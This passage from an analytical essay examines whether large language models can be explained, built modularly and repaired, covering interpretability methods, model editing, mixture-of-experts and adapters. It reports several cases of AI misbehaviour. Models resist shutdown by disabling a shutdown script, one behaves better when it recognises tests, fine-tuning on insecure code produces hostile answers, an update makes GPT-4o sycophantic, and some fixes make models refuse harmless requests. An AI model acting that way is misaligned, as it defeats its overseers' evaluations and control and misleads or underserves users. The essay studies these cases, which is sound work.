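This multiplication works only because the researchers hold the model's attention fixed at its values for that prompt. Attention determines which earlier tokens each position draws on. The graph can therefore show what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model attended to that position.

In the best-known case, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Claude answers "Austin". The model might have memorised the whole association or identified the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital city, and these combine with the Texas features to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also has a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to do some of both.

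The graph was a hypothesis about the real model, because the researchers had grouped related features by hand and the transcoder only imitates the model. They tested it by suppressing the Texas features in Claude and adding the pattern for California, and Claude then answered "Sacramento". This is a small example of a short account that correctly predicts the result of an untried case, which Worden says nobody can have for a large network.

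The method doesn't always work this well. Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even a good graph leaves out most of what the model is doing. The success rate in everyday use may differ, because the researchers picked the prompts and many were short questions with a one-word answer.

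### Disappointing results

If the features that sparse autoencoders find are real, they should be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. The team compared them with linear probes, which multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results, and flag the prompt if the total is high enough. Linear probes are about the simplest detectors possible, and they beat the autoencoders. The team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders.

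Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found much the same on a wider range of classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The autoencoders seemed promising for some other jobs, such as spotting poor-quality data, but simple methods gave similar results there too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to do better, admit that promising results fooled them repeatedly and that each advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

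These tests are a little unfair to autoencoders. Training a probe requires knowing what to look for and having labelled examples of it, whereas an autoencoder can find things nobody had thought of. A feature could also be a real part of the model's computation without being the best detector of harmful prompts.

A failure reported by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) is harder to excuse, because they made artificial data from a known set of features and could check whether autoencoders found the right ones. In the conference version of their paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data. The Texas example shows how this can happen, because f = (2, 1, 1) reconstructs the activations perfectly but gives the wrong interpretation of them. The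 penalty is supposed to rule out such answers, but in this test it mostly didn't. Autoencoders may do better on language models than on the artificial data, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against.

### DeepMind changes course

In December 2025, the DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda, who had worked out the clock algorithm for addition, announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it was disappointed by the progress of such ambitious work, including its own, and that a near-complete explanation of a model still seems far out of reach.

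They give several reasons. The autoencoders' errors show no sign of going away. A larger autoencoder picks up concepts that had been hidden in a smaller one's error, so the error contains real information. If a researcher disables a component, other components may compensate, which makes the disabled one look less important than it is. And a modern model may reason for thousands of tokens and use outside tools, with each random choice of a token affecting everything after it. That makes the algorithm to be explained much more complicated than anything that happens in one pass through the network.

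The team thinks networks contain some understandable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics, which also matters for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the understandable part and made little progress on the rest. If this is right, premise 1 is true of a large model as a whole but false of some of the most important things it does.

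The team now starts with a practical problem, picks a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. It thinks the field put too much effort into autoencoders, but still considers them good for discovering the unexpected. They have revealed, for instance, that models keep track of whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott had criticised the ambitious programme more severely in May 2025, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that years of work had produced little of practical value. People who study complex systems usually work at a higher level, as meteorologists do when they predict a storm without tracking air molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott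 therefore want researchers to start with broad patterns of activity across a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, rather than build up from small components.

This is a good argument against one research method, but it supports Worden less than it may seem to. Meteorologists have a tractable theory of storms that isn't about molecules. If networks are like the weather, some short, useful theories of them may exist at a higher level, although weather forecasts get less accurate further into the future.

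### The case for carrying on

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, calls this an awkward time for the field because its successes are multiplying while outsiders are sceptical or even dismissive. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks his colleagues are giving up too soon. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published a few days after DeepMind's announcement, he compares shallow methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. The fix might last, but you don't know why it worked, so you can't tell when it will stop working. An explanation of the mechanism is more likely to remain useful when the models change.

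Gao says that every existing interpretability method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. One strict test of an explanation is to replace a model's activations with the ones the explanation implies, then check whether the model still performs as well. Gao finds the zero scores encouraging in one respect, because with such demanding tests researchers can tell when their methods improve.

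His best evidence of improvement is OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, also from 2025. The researchers trained models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, instead of trying to explain an ordinary model after training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes tangled interactions less likely. For a given task, the researchers removed every unit the model didn't need and studied what was left.

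One task was to close quoted text in a Python program with the right mark, single or double, and the network's method can be explained in a few steps. Near the start of the network, one unit responds to both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention component uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to where the text has to end. That value determines which mark the model writes.

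Gao compares such circuits with one that other researchers published in 2022, which explained how GPT-2 picks the right name to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". That circuit involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it didn't cover the half of the network's machinery outside the attention heads. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. They also pass a somewhat stricter test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with its average value over the training text. Circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predict text equally well.

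OpenAI estimates that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion in a weight-sparse version. OpenAI's researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The DeepMind team sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the leading models, and Gao agrees that this method won't scale to them by itself. He hopes to make an interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, and to learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

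This shows that designers can trade performance for a short explanation, which is an exception to premise 1. But a company that made this trade would fall years behind its competitors. The exception could become important if someone finds a more efficient method, or if people need to understand only a small part of a model and can make just that part sparse, as Gao suggests.

### What the replies disagree about

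One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thinks that no person can fully understand a model, because models absorb more detail from the world than anyone can hold. Gao could answer that a person only needs to be able to look up the relevant detail for a given question. But to be sure of the answer, the person must also know that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it, which requires knowing about the rest of the network. This is the strongest objection in the exchange, and Gross and colleagues had the same problem with small leftover patterns in a model about a million times smaller.

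Other critics worry more about what DeepMind's approach leaves out. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their discoveries around practical benefits within ten years. Similarly, *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that if researchers judge every method by its performance on a task, simple methods that explain nothing will keep winning, and work that produces understanding will die out. The DeepMind team partly accepts this and wants some researchers to keep following their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

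*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another reply from December 2025, argues that each camp is partly right. It says pragmatic work pays too little attention to how a network builds complex computations out of simpler ones, while the ambitious programme is very indirect and may be impossible. It proposes training an AI assistant to interpret another model, using a task that requires knowledge of that model's internals, such as predicting its behaviour from its activations. One half of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the other half answers people's questions using only that list. People can read the list too, which gives them some check on the answers.

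This method would improve with more data and computing power, as language models have. But if people understand only the assistant's answers, any tractable theory of the model is inside a second opaque network. That may not matter much for repairs, since people can test the fix the assistant suggests. It matters more when someone has to decide whether to believe the assistant's report that nothing is wrong.

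### What an engineer can do with partial understanding

The most impressive practical result so far required very little understanding of the model. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people, and unexpectedly measured a rate of 0%. This was because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and behaved especially well in the ones it recognised.

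*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering the model. They recorded its activations on two contrasting prompts, one that suggests a test and one that doesn't. They then subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a pattern v that roughly represents "this is a test". While the model ran, they replaced its activations x with x − αv, where α sets the strength of the change. With this pattern partly removed, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time.

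The true rate may not be 8%. The steering only partly solved the problem, so some of the good behaviour may still have occurred because the model thought it was being tested. Subtracting the pattern may also have caused some of the bad behaviour, if the pattern was related to misbehaviour as well as to tests. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but says that researchers have to check for it. Either way, Anthropic learned that its 0% result could not be trusted, which its ordinary tests had not revealed.

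Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5's internals to control its behaviour without needing to know how the model recognises a test. A pattern from one pair of prompts worked best, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them. Nanda's team doesn't count the result as interpretability, because Anthropic was controlling the model rather than explaining it.

Engineers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. The DeepMind team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and found that what looked like self-preservation was confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. But written reasoning doesn't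 always accurately reflect what a model computes. Other researchers also found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

These cases weaken the argument that large models are too complex to improve. An engineer can try a fix based on even a crude theory of the fault, then check whether it works. Most car mechanics work this way and don't need a complete theory of the car.

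Partial understanding helps much less when someone wants to show that a model has no dangerous behaviour. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, though one could be in the other 70%. In practice, no one can measure that percentage, because doing so would require knowing what the unexamined part does. Barez and colleagues add that people who examine a stand-in, such as a transcoder, may miss a mechanism in the model because the stand-in computes the same outputs in a different way.

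In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda argued for making do with partial understanding. The interview's summary suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help if combined with other safeguards. At those rates, a monitor catches any given concept 81% of the time. If a harmful plan involves five concepts and the monitor catches or misses each one independently, it catches all five only 35% of the time but misses all five less than once in a thousand times. Partial understanding could therefore work very well for spotting a warning sign, but not for uncovering the whole plan. The misses are unlikely to be independent, though, because a model that represents one part of a plan in an unusual way may well do the same with the others.

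Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Researchers have short theories of some things that large models do, and can use them to find faults and occasionally to correct a misleading test. They have no short theory of everything a large model might do, so the premise still supports an assurance limit. It gives much less support to a capability limit, because people can improve a model one fix at a time without a complete theory.

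### Whether explanation is catching up

Interpretability methods have so far kept up with the size of even the biggest models, but not with the growth in what models can do. In 2022 researchers were tracing circuits in GPT-2, and by 2025 Anthropic was tracing them in a commercial model.

Barez and colleagues are more pessimistic about large models. They note that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised processors, and conclude that the method remains intractable for the leading models. But training the model itself takes far longer. By a common rule of thumb, training needs six operations per parameter per token. For 9 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens, that is about 4 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 300,000 hours on a processor that performs 400 trillion a second. The transcoders would then add at most a few per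 cent to the computing cost. The share could rise for bigger models, which may need disproportionately more features, but a company that can afford to train a model probably has the money to make a rough map of it.

The survey's other concerns are more convincing. Many current models, such as Instella, are mixtures of experts, in which changing one layer can alter which experts later layers use. A researcher then can't easily separate the direct effects of the change from the effects of using different experts. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, a single layer has about 400 trillion possible combinations of experts.

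Long tasks are a bigger problem, because an attribution graph explains one token and takes skilled people some time to interpret. A model that works on a program for an afternoon may produce a hundred thousand tokens, and the decision that mattered could be in any of them. The length of the tasks models can do has grown much faster than researchers' ability to read the graphs.

Interpretability therefore now depends heavily on automation. In the standard method, a language model reads the texts that most strongly activate a feature and proposes a description, such as "Python code that opens files". A second model then predicts the feature's activity on new texts from the description alone. If the predictions correlate well with the real activity, the description passes. Researchers can process millions of features this way with hardly any human labour.

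People still need to check the results, because a model that makes a systematic mistake will repeat it for every feature it describes, and may be more likely to report its successes than its failures. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts check a random sample, say 5%. For ten million features, that would be 500,000 descriptions. At one minute each, one expert would need about four years of full-time work, and the company would have replaced the model several times by then.

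Researchers have also built AI agents that investigate a model on their own, choosing experiments and testing hypotheses. The agents can use tools that examine the model's internals, or they can ask the model questions and study its answers. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, giving the agents current tools for reading activations brought no clear benefit over questioning the model.

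## Modularity: whether a network can be built and changed in parts

Boiten thinks engineers can't build a neural network in pieces, repair one piece without disturbing the rest, or test a piece by itself. But a network might allow some of these and not others, and each may involve different trade-offs.

### Two watchmakers

The classic argument for building things in parts is a story by Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and when a watchmaker answers, whatever he is putting together falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch as one long assembly, so he loses all his work on it when he takes a call. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. He must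 complete 111 small assemblies per watch, but when he takes a call he loses only his work on the current one.

Suppose the phone interrupts 1% of steps. Adding the last part of an assembly then takes 1/0.99 tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker has to put together all the earlier parts. If S(k) is the average number of steps needed to finish k parts, including the wasted ones, then

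S(k) = (1 + S(k − 1)) / 0.99, which works out as S(k) = (0.99⁻ᵏ − 1) / 0.01.

Assembling ten parts takes about 10.6 steps, so Hora needs 1,174 steps for his 111 assemblies. Tempus, who assembles all thousand parts in one go, needs 2,316,257. At ten seconds a step, Hora finishes a watch in a little over three hours, while Tempus needs almost nine months of nonstop work.

Simon put the ratio at about 4,000, but the correct figure is 1,973. Saltzer (1996) wrote *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper for a computer engineering course at MIT. It derives the correct figure and explains that Simon multiplied ratios that should not be combined. Saltzer also points out that Simon gives no arguments against dividing a system into parts. Dividing it may take more components or rule out a function that people need, and the right division can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible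 wrong ones.

A company training a network can save a copy of the weights whenever it likes, so an interruption doesn't destroy its work as phone calls destroyed Tempus's. But the company can still lose progress when a fix damages something the network already did well.

### How interactions slow improvement

Simon's watchmakers already have a good design, while *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models how a design improves through trial and error. A technology has n components, each with a cost, and changing one component also changes the d − 1 others that depend on it. Each attempt consists of picking a component at random and drawing new random costs for it and those d − 1 others. If the total cost of these d components falls, the change stays. Otherwise, the old costs return.

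The simplest case is a single component that affects nothing else (d = 1) and has a cost c between 0 and 1. If every new cost in that range is equally likely, an attempt to improve the component succeeds with probability c, and a success cuts the cost in half on average. The expected saving per attempt is therefore c × c/2. At a cost of 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, but at 0.01 only one in a hundred does. Progress slows because a random change to an already good design will probably make it worse.

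When d components change together, their new costs must all be low at once. If each new cost is a random number between 0 and 1, the chance that they add up to less than a small total s is sᵈ/d!, so halving s divides that chance by 2ᵈ.

McNerney and colleagues also allow for components that are hard to improve even by themselves. The chance that a component's new cost is below x is proportional to x raised to the power γ, so a higher γ makes very low costs rarer. The chance of a successful attempt is then roughly proportional to c^(γd), and a success still saves an amount proportional to c. If t is the number of attempts and K is a constant, the average rate of change is

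dc/dt = −K c^(γd + 1).

This equation implies that c^(−γd) grows by the same amount, γdK, with every attempt. After many attempts it is proportional to t, so

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd)).

Halving the cost therefore takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts. With γ = 1, the multiple is 2 when d = 1, 8 when d = 3, and 1,024 when d = 10. The cost of a typical manufactured product falls by about 20% each time the total number ever made doubles. If the number made is a fair stand-in for the number of attempts, γd is about 3 for such products.

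The number of components, n, affects only K and not the exponent, so a bigger design improves more slowly by a constant factor but follows the same kind of curve. In this model, a machine with a million parts that don't affect one another has better long-term prospects than one with twenty parts that have to change ten at a time.

In real designs, some components are easier to change than others. A component can improve when someone changes it or another component that affects it, so its progress depends on the easiest of these routes. McNerney and colleagues define a technology's design complexity as the number of components that must change together to improve the slowest-improving component by its easiest route. In one of their simulations, six of the seven components can improve through changes that involve at most two components, but the seventh needs four to change at once. In the long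 run, nearly all the remaining cost is in the seventh, and each halving of the cost takes 16 times as many attempts. The cost also falls erratically, with long periods of no change and occasional big drops.

If each weight in a language model counted as a component, d would be in the billions and trial and error would be hopeless. Models still improve because training calculates which way to move each weight instead of guessing. McNerney and colleagues say that a designer with some knowledge should do better than their model predicts. But engineers still rely heavily on trial and error when they choose training data, rewards and fixes. At that level, it makes more sense to treat a model's behaviours as the components. Then d is the number of behaviours that change when someone tries to change one, which researchers can measure.

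### Changing a single fact

The smallest useful repair to a language model would be to correct one fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) showed how to do this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, for instance by making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They treat part of a layer as a kind of lookup table. A pattern k that represents the subject goes in, a grid of weights W multiplies it, and a pattern v that carries facts about the subject comes out. To replace v with a new pattern v′, the simplest method is to add this grid to W:

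(v′ − v)kᵀ / (k · k)

The layer now turns k into v′, as intended. But its output for any other subject, with pattern j, also changes, by (v′ − v) multiplied by (k · j)/(k · k). This side effect is zero only if the two patterns don't overlap, and under superposition many patterns do. The two-unit patterns for Texas and football from the previous section have an overlap of −0.5, so editing Texas would change the output for football by half as much in the opposite direction.

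Overlaps in a real model are far smaller, and Meng and colleagues adjust the edit to disturb common inputs less. But side effects accumulate. If each edit disturbs an unrelated fact by 1% of the intended change, in a random direction, the typical total disturbance is 10% after 100 edits and as large as a deliberate edit after 10,000.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) saw this kind of accumulation in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. As they edited more facts, the models first gradually forgot earlier edits and got worse at other tasks, then abruptly collapsed. Newer methods delay the damage by restricting each edit to directions that other stored facts barely use.

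An edit can also fail to change facts that depend on it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy and give the local language as Italian. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested about 5,000 edits for consequences like these. The editing methods often failed to update the related facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

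This is a problem for anyone who hopes to maintain a model like a database. In the telephone directory from the section on opacity, correcting one line is enough because nothing else depends on it. Facts about the world depend on one another, so an edit that changed only one fact would leave the model inconsistent.

### Changing one kind of behaviour

Companies usually change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training it a little more on examples of what they want. This can also change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that has a security hole, and doesn't mention it. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Yet on a selection of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model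 gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

In a second version of the training data, the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class, and the assistant's code is the same. Models trained on this version didn't turn hostile, so random damage to the network from training on the code doesn't explain the hostility. Most likely, deceiving the user was already connected in the network to other bad behaviour, and the training strengthened what they had in common. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, later reported evidence for this. A feature associated with toxic characters largely controlled the effect, and further training on a few hundred harmless examples mostly reversed it.

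A company can cause a side effect like this by accident. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and too willing to endorse users' bad ideas. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it. The update had combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that the combination may have made the model more flattering. The update had done well in standard tests and small-scale trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery.

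That is a clear failure of modularity, because the company had evaluated each change separately and the results didn't hold when the changes were combined. A suitable test could have caught it. To judge how bad side effects usually are, it helps to look at many fixes, not only the famous disasters.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide such a collection in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise fine-tuning methods to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and the invention of unsupported claims. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. A separate program tested each trained model for the fault and for general knowledge, maths and following explicit instructions. It rejected the model if any of these three abilities clearly got worse.

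The best method for each fault worked, and it also worked on a test that the agents had never seen. General knowledge mostly held up, and so did maths, although the fix for one fault, reward hacking, cost 10 points in maths. But instruction-following fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. No single fall was statistically significant, because the test was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Ten falls out of ten are much harder to dismiss. If the fixes really had no effect, this would be like tossing ten tails in a row, which happens about once in a thousand times. (The evidence isn't quite that strong, because some of the ten cases began with the same model and so shared any luck in its original score.)

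The agents also tried to fix ten faults at once in two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Of 340 attempts on the smaller of these models, 116 improved all ten faults and only two made any fault significantly worse, which is surprisingly few given Boiten's worry that repairing one error will introduce another. A more common side effect was that the model started refusing harmless requests. Chen and colleagues rejected 73 of the attempts, 69 of them at least partly for this reason. The safest rejected model scored 48 on their combined measure of safety gains, while the best model they accepted scored less than 22.

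That gap somewhat overstates the trade-off. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means refusing a completely harmless request, the rejected model averaged only 1.87. The rule allowed no measurable increase over the original model's 1.01, but a company might accept slightly more caution in exchange for twice the safety gain.

These results suggest that d is more than one for a model's behaviours but isn't enormous. They also show a difference from McNerney's model, in which the components that change along with the chosen one get random new costs, so interactions only make improvement harder. In a network, related behaviours often improve together, which is how a few thousand examples can make a model more honest in situations that none of the examples mention. Engineers therefore wouldn't want to remove all the connections between behaviours, because the ones that spread harmful changes also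 spread useful ones.

Engineers can therefore keep improving a network that they can't change piece by piece, provided they test for side effects and discard the fixes that cause them. But they have to know what to test for. When Chen and colleagues had the agents optimise for a single test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data, the winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On two other tests of the same resistance, it closed 2% of the gap in one and widened it by 12% in the other.

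### Experts that are not specialists

Engineers may be able to build networks that are easier to separate into parts than ordinary ones. Mixture-of-experts models such as Instella seem an obvious candidate, because each layer contains several separate blocks called experts. A learned switch called the router scores every expert for the current token and picks the few with the highest scores. If it picks two experts with scores of 2 and 1, a standard formula (the softmax) gives them weights of e²/(e² + e) = 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer adds their outputs in those proportions.

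Despite their name, the experts in most mixture-of-experts models don't specialize in subjects such as chemistry or law. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the French company Mistral AI reported that its model's router had no obvious preference for particular experts on particular topics. It sent biology papers to much the same experts as philosophy papers. Its choices had more to do with syntax, such as the indentation in computer code.

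Designers use experts to save computing, which doesn't require each expert to match a subject. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps all the experts about equally busy, which discourages any of them from handling only a rare subject such as tax law. *EMO* (2026) also explains that the router in a standard model chooses experts for each token independently, so one sentence about chemistry may pass through most of the experts in a layer. The model therefore has no chemistry expert that an engineer could remove or test alone. This kind of modularity doesn't reduce performance, but it doesn't help engineers work on one skill at a time either.

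*EMO* tries to get real specialists by changing how experts are chosen during training. The router picks a subset of experts for each document, and every token in the document has to use that subset. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so groups of experts should come to specialise, and a user who only needs one subject could run just the relevant group. Deciding on the subjects in advance and assigning an expert to each would be simpler, but someone would have to label all the training data, and the labels would reflect human guesses about where one subject ends and another begins. Finding the right division is difficult, as Saltzer pointed out, and *EMO* leaves it to the training process.

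### Adapters and averages

Engineers can also add to a network without changing its existing weights, usually with a low-rank adapter (LoRA). They freeze a grid of weights W and train two thin grids, A and B, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. In an adapter of rank 8, A is 8 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 8, so together they have about 65,500 weights, or 0.4% of the number in W. A company can store hundreds of adapters for different customers and switch between them.

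How closely an adapter matches full fine-tuning depends on how much it has to learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained models on large amounts of code and maths, and found that adapters learned less than full fine-tuning but did less damage to other abilities. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, found that well-tuned adapters can match full fine-tuning when trained on smaller amounts of data.

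An adapter therefore needs few resources, and removing it restores the original model exactly, so mistakes are easy to undo. But while it is attached, it can affect anything the network does. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, to produce the broad misbehaviour that Betley's team had found. Engineers also can't test an adapter by itself, because A and B do nothing useful without W. They have to test the whole model with the adapter attached, and test it again if they attach a second one.

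In model merging, an even simpler method, engineers train copies of a model on different skills and then average their weights, hoping that the result has all the skills. This can work if the copies' weights have not moved far from their common starting point. If they have, units in the same position may detect different things. Suppose the first unit in one network detects Texas and the second detects football, while in the other network the roles are reversed. Either network works, but if you average their weights, both units respond weakly to both topics and neither can tell them apart.

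Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) report in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that merging separately trained copies of a model can fail badly. Their starting model, with 7 billion parameters, scored an average of 31.3 over seven kinds of task. When they trained separate copies fairly lightly for maths, code, tool use and safety, then averaged the copies, the score rose to 36.9. When some of the copies also went through a heavier stage of training on large collections of maths or code, the merged model scored 6.5. Each copy could pass its own tests before merging, and those results would not have predicted the merged model's failure.

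### Experts trained apart

More recent work keeps the separately trained parts as separate blocks instead of averaging everything. One early method, Branch-Train-MiX, trains several copies of a model on different data, turns the main processing blocks of each copy into experts, averages the remaining weights, and then trains the combined model. *MixtureKit* (2025) argues that this breaks up the experts, so they are no longer intact modules. Branch-Train-Stitch instead leaves each expert whole and trains only light connecting layers, which carry information between the experts and a central model.

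*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) went further and avoided joint training of the experts altogether. It was designed to let organisations such as hospitals and news publishers contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each organisation starts with the same public model, copies its processing blocks, and trains only the copy on its own data, while the original blocks and all the shared parts stay frozen. This trains the copy, which becomes a new expert, to work alongside the public one. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same public expert, they can usually work with one another too, even though they were never trained together.

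The router doesn't need joint training either. Each expert i has its own list of numbers rᵢ, which starts as an average representation of the expert's documents, and its score for a token x is rᵢ · x. Engineers add or remove an expert by adding or deleting its list in the router. Each expert is trained against only the public model, so its scores may be too high when the router has seven others to choose from. Shi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a little from each expert's score.

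They first tried this with experts for maths, code and educational text. The public model averaged 36.9 on a set of standard tests, and FlexOlmo, with a little extra training of the router on public data, averaged 47.8. A version whose experts had not learned to work with the public model averaged only 38.8, so parts trained without regard to one another don't work well together afterwards. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on everything together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing but half the data, and 51.5 with all the data and twice the computing. Modularity therefore lowers the score by at most a few points, and may not lower it at all when computing power is the constraint. A modular model takes more computing to run, though. In another experiment, a three-expert version beat a conventional model but needed 2.5 times the computing for each use.

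In return, FlexOlmo offers a guarantee that edited and fine-tuned models lack: removing an expert also removes the influence of any data that only that expert trained on. This holds as long as any later training of the router uses only public data, as it did here. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from a version with eight experts, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. An operator could use an expert trained on toxic text to help detect abuse, and leave it out of a public chatbot. Removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model loses an ability, however, because other experts may have learned similar things from other sources.

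Morrison and colleagues extended the method to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems step by step. Keeping the shared parts frozen worked badly here. These stages seem to change how a model directs its attention as well as what it knows, and attention is one of the shared parts. The researchers had to let each expert alter some of the shared weights and then average the different versions, so the modules are no longer completely separate. The combined model, which also contains an expert that preserves the original, kept almost all of each specialist's skill. Their scores, out of 100, were:

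| Skill | Specialist before joining | Combined model | Single model retrained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.8 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Code | 50.4 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 46.4 | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.4 |

Across all seven kinds of task, the combined model averaged 49.1 and the retrained one 50.5. The comparison slightly favors the modular approach, because the combined model has five sets of processing blocks and the retrained one has one. The combined model also did much worse on code. The score for ordinary chat fell from 48.9 to 38.7, although the researchers say that adding a new skill doesn't harm existing ones. Full retraining produced more than half as large a drop, so much of the drop probably comes from the new training data and not from modularity.

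Training separate experts could save a lot of labour. Suppose a company adds ten skills, one at a time. Retraining on everything at each step would mean training on 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 skills' worth of data, compared with ten for separate experts. Different teams can also train the experts at the same time, so Boiten's claim that a network has no parts to assign to separate teams is wrong for models of this kind.

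Premise 2, that engineers cannot develop, change or test a trained network in parts, is therefore too strong. It describes how companies usually train large models, but they could train them in parts with a moderate penalty, at least at the scale that researchers have tried. The biggest FlexOlmo model has 37 billion parameters, and the penalty might be different for models many times larger. This is still a far better trade-off than the weight-sparse models in the previous section, which need at least a hundred times the computing. A company that could no longer improve its models as a whole would have a reasonable alternative, so the fact that models aren't usually built in parts is poor evidence for a capability limit.

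The premise that large models are too hard to engineer holds up best for testing. In Morrison's experiment, a specialist's test scores were a good guide to its performance in the combined model, but in FlexOlmo they were not. With eight experts, FlexOlmo scored 48.5 in maths, below the 53.1 of a model trained only on the maths data. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it scored 60.4, while the best specialist scored 56.5. The router mixes experts at every layer, so the combined model can do things that none of its parts do alone. Some of this new behaviour will be welcome, but some will not, and testing each expert separately won't reveal the unwanted behaviour.

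Boiten's programmers can use a verified component without looking inside it because it has a specification. A verified sorting routine, for example, puts every list it is given in order, so a program that needs a sorted list can depend on it. A maths expert comes with a score of 56% on some maths problems. The score helps in choosing between two experts, but the rest of the system can't use it to determine which answers are correct.

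## Progress without understanding: how large models are trained and improved

According to premise 3, sustained progress in engineering needs either a tractable theory or separable parts. Ordinary large models have neither, but engineers improve them anyway, partly because training guides the search for good weights.

### Moving every weight at once

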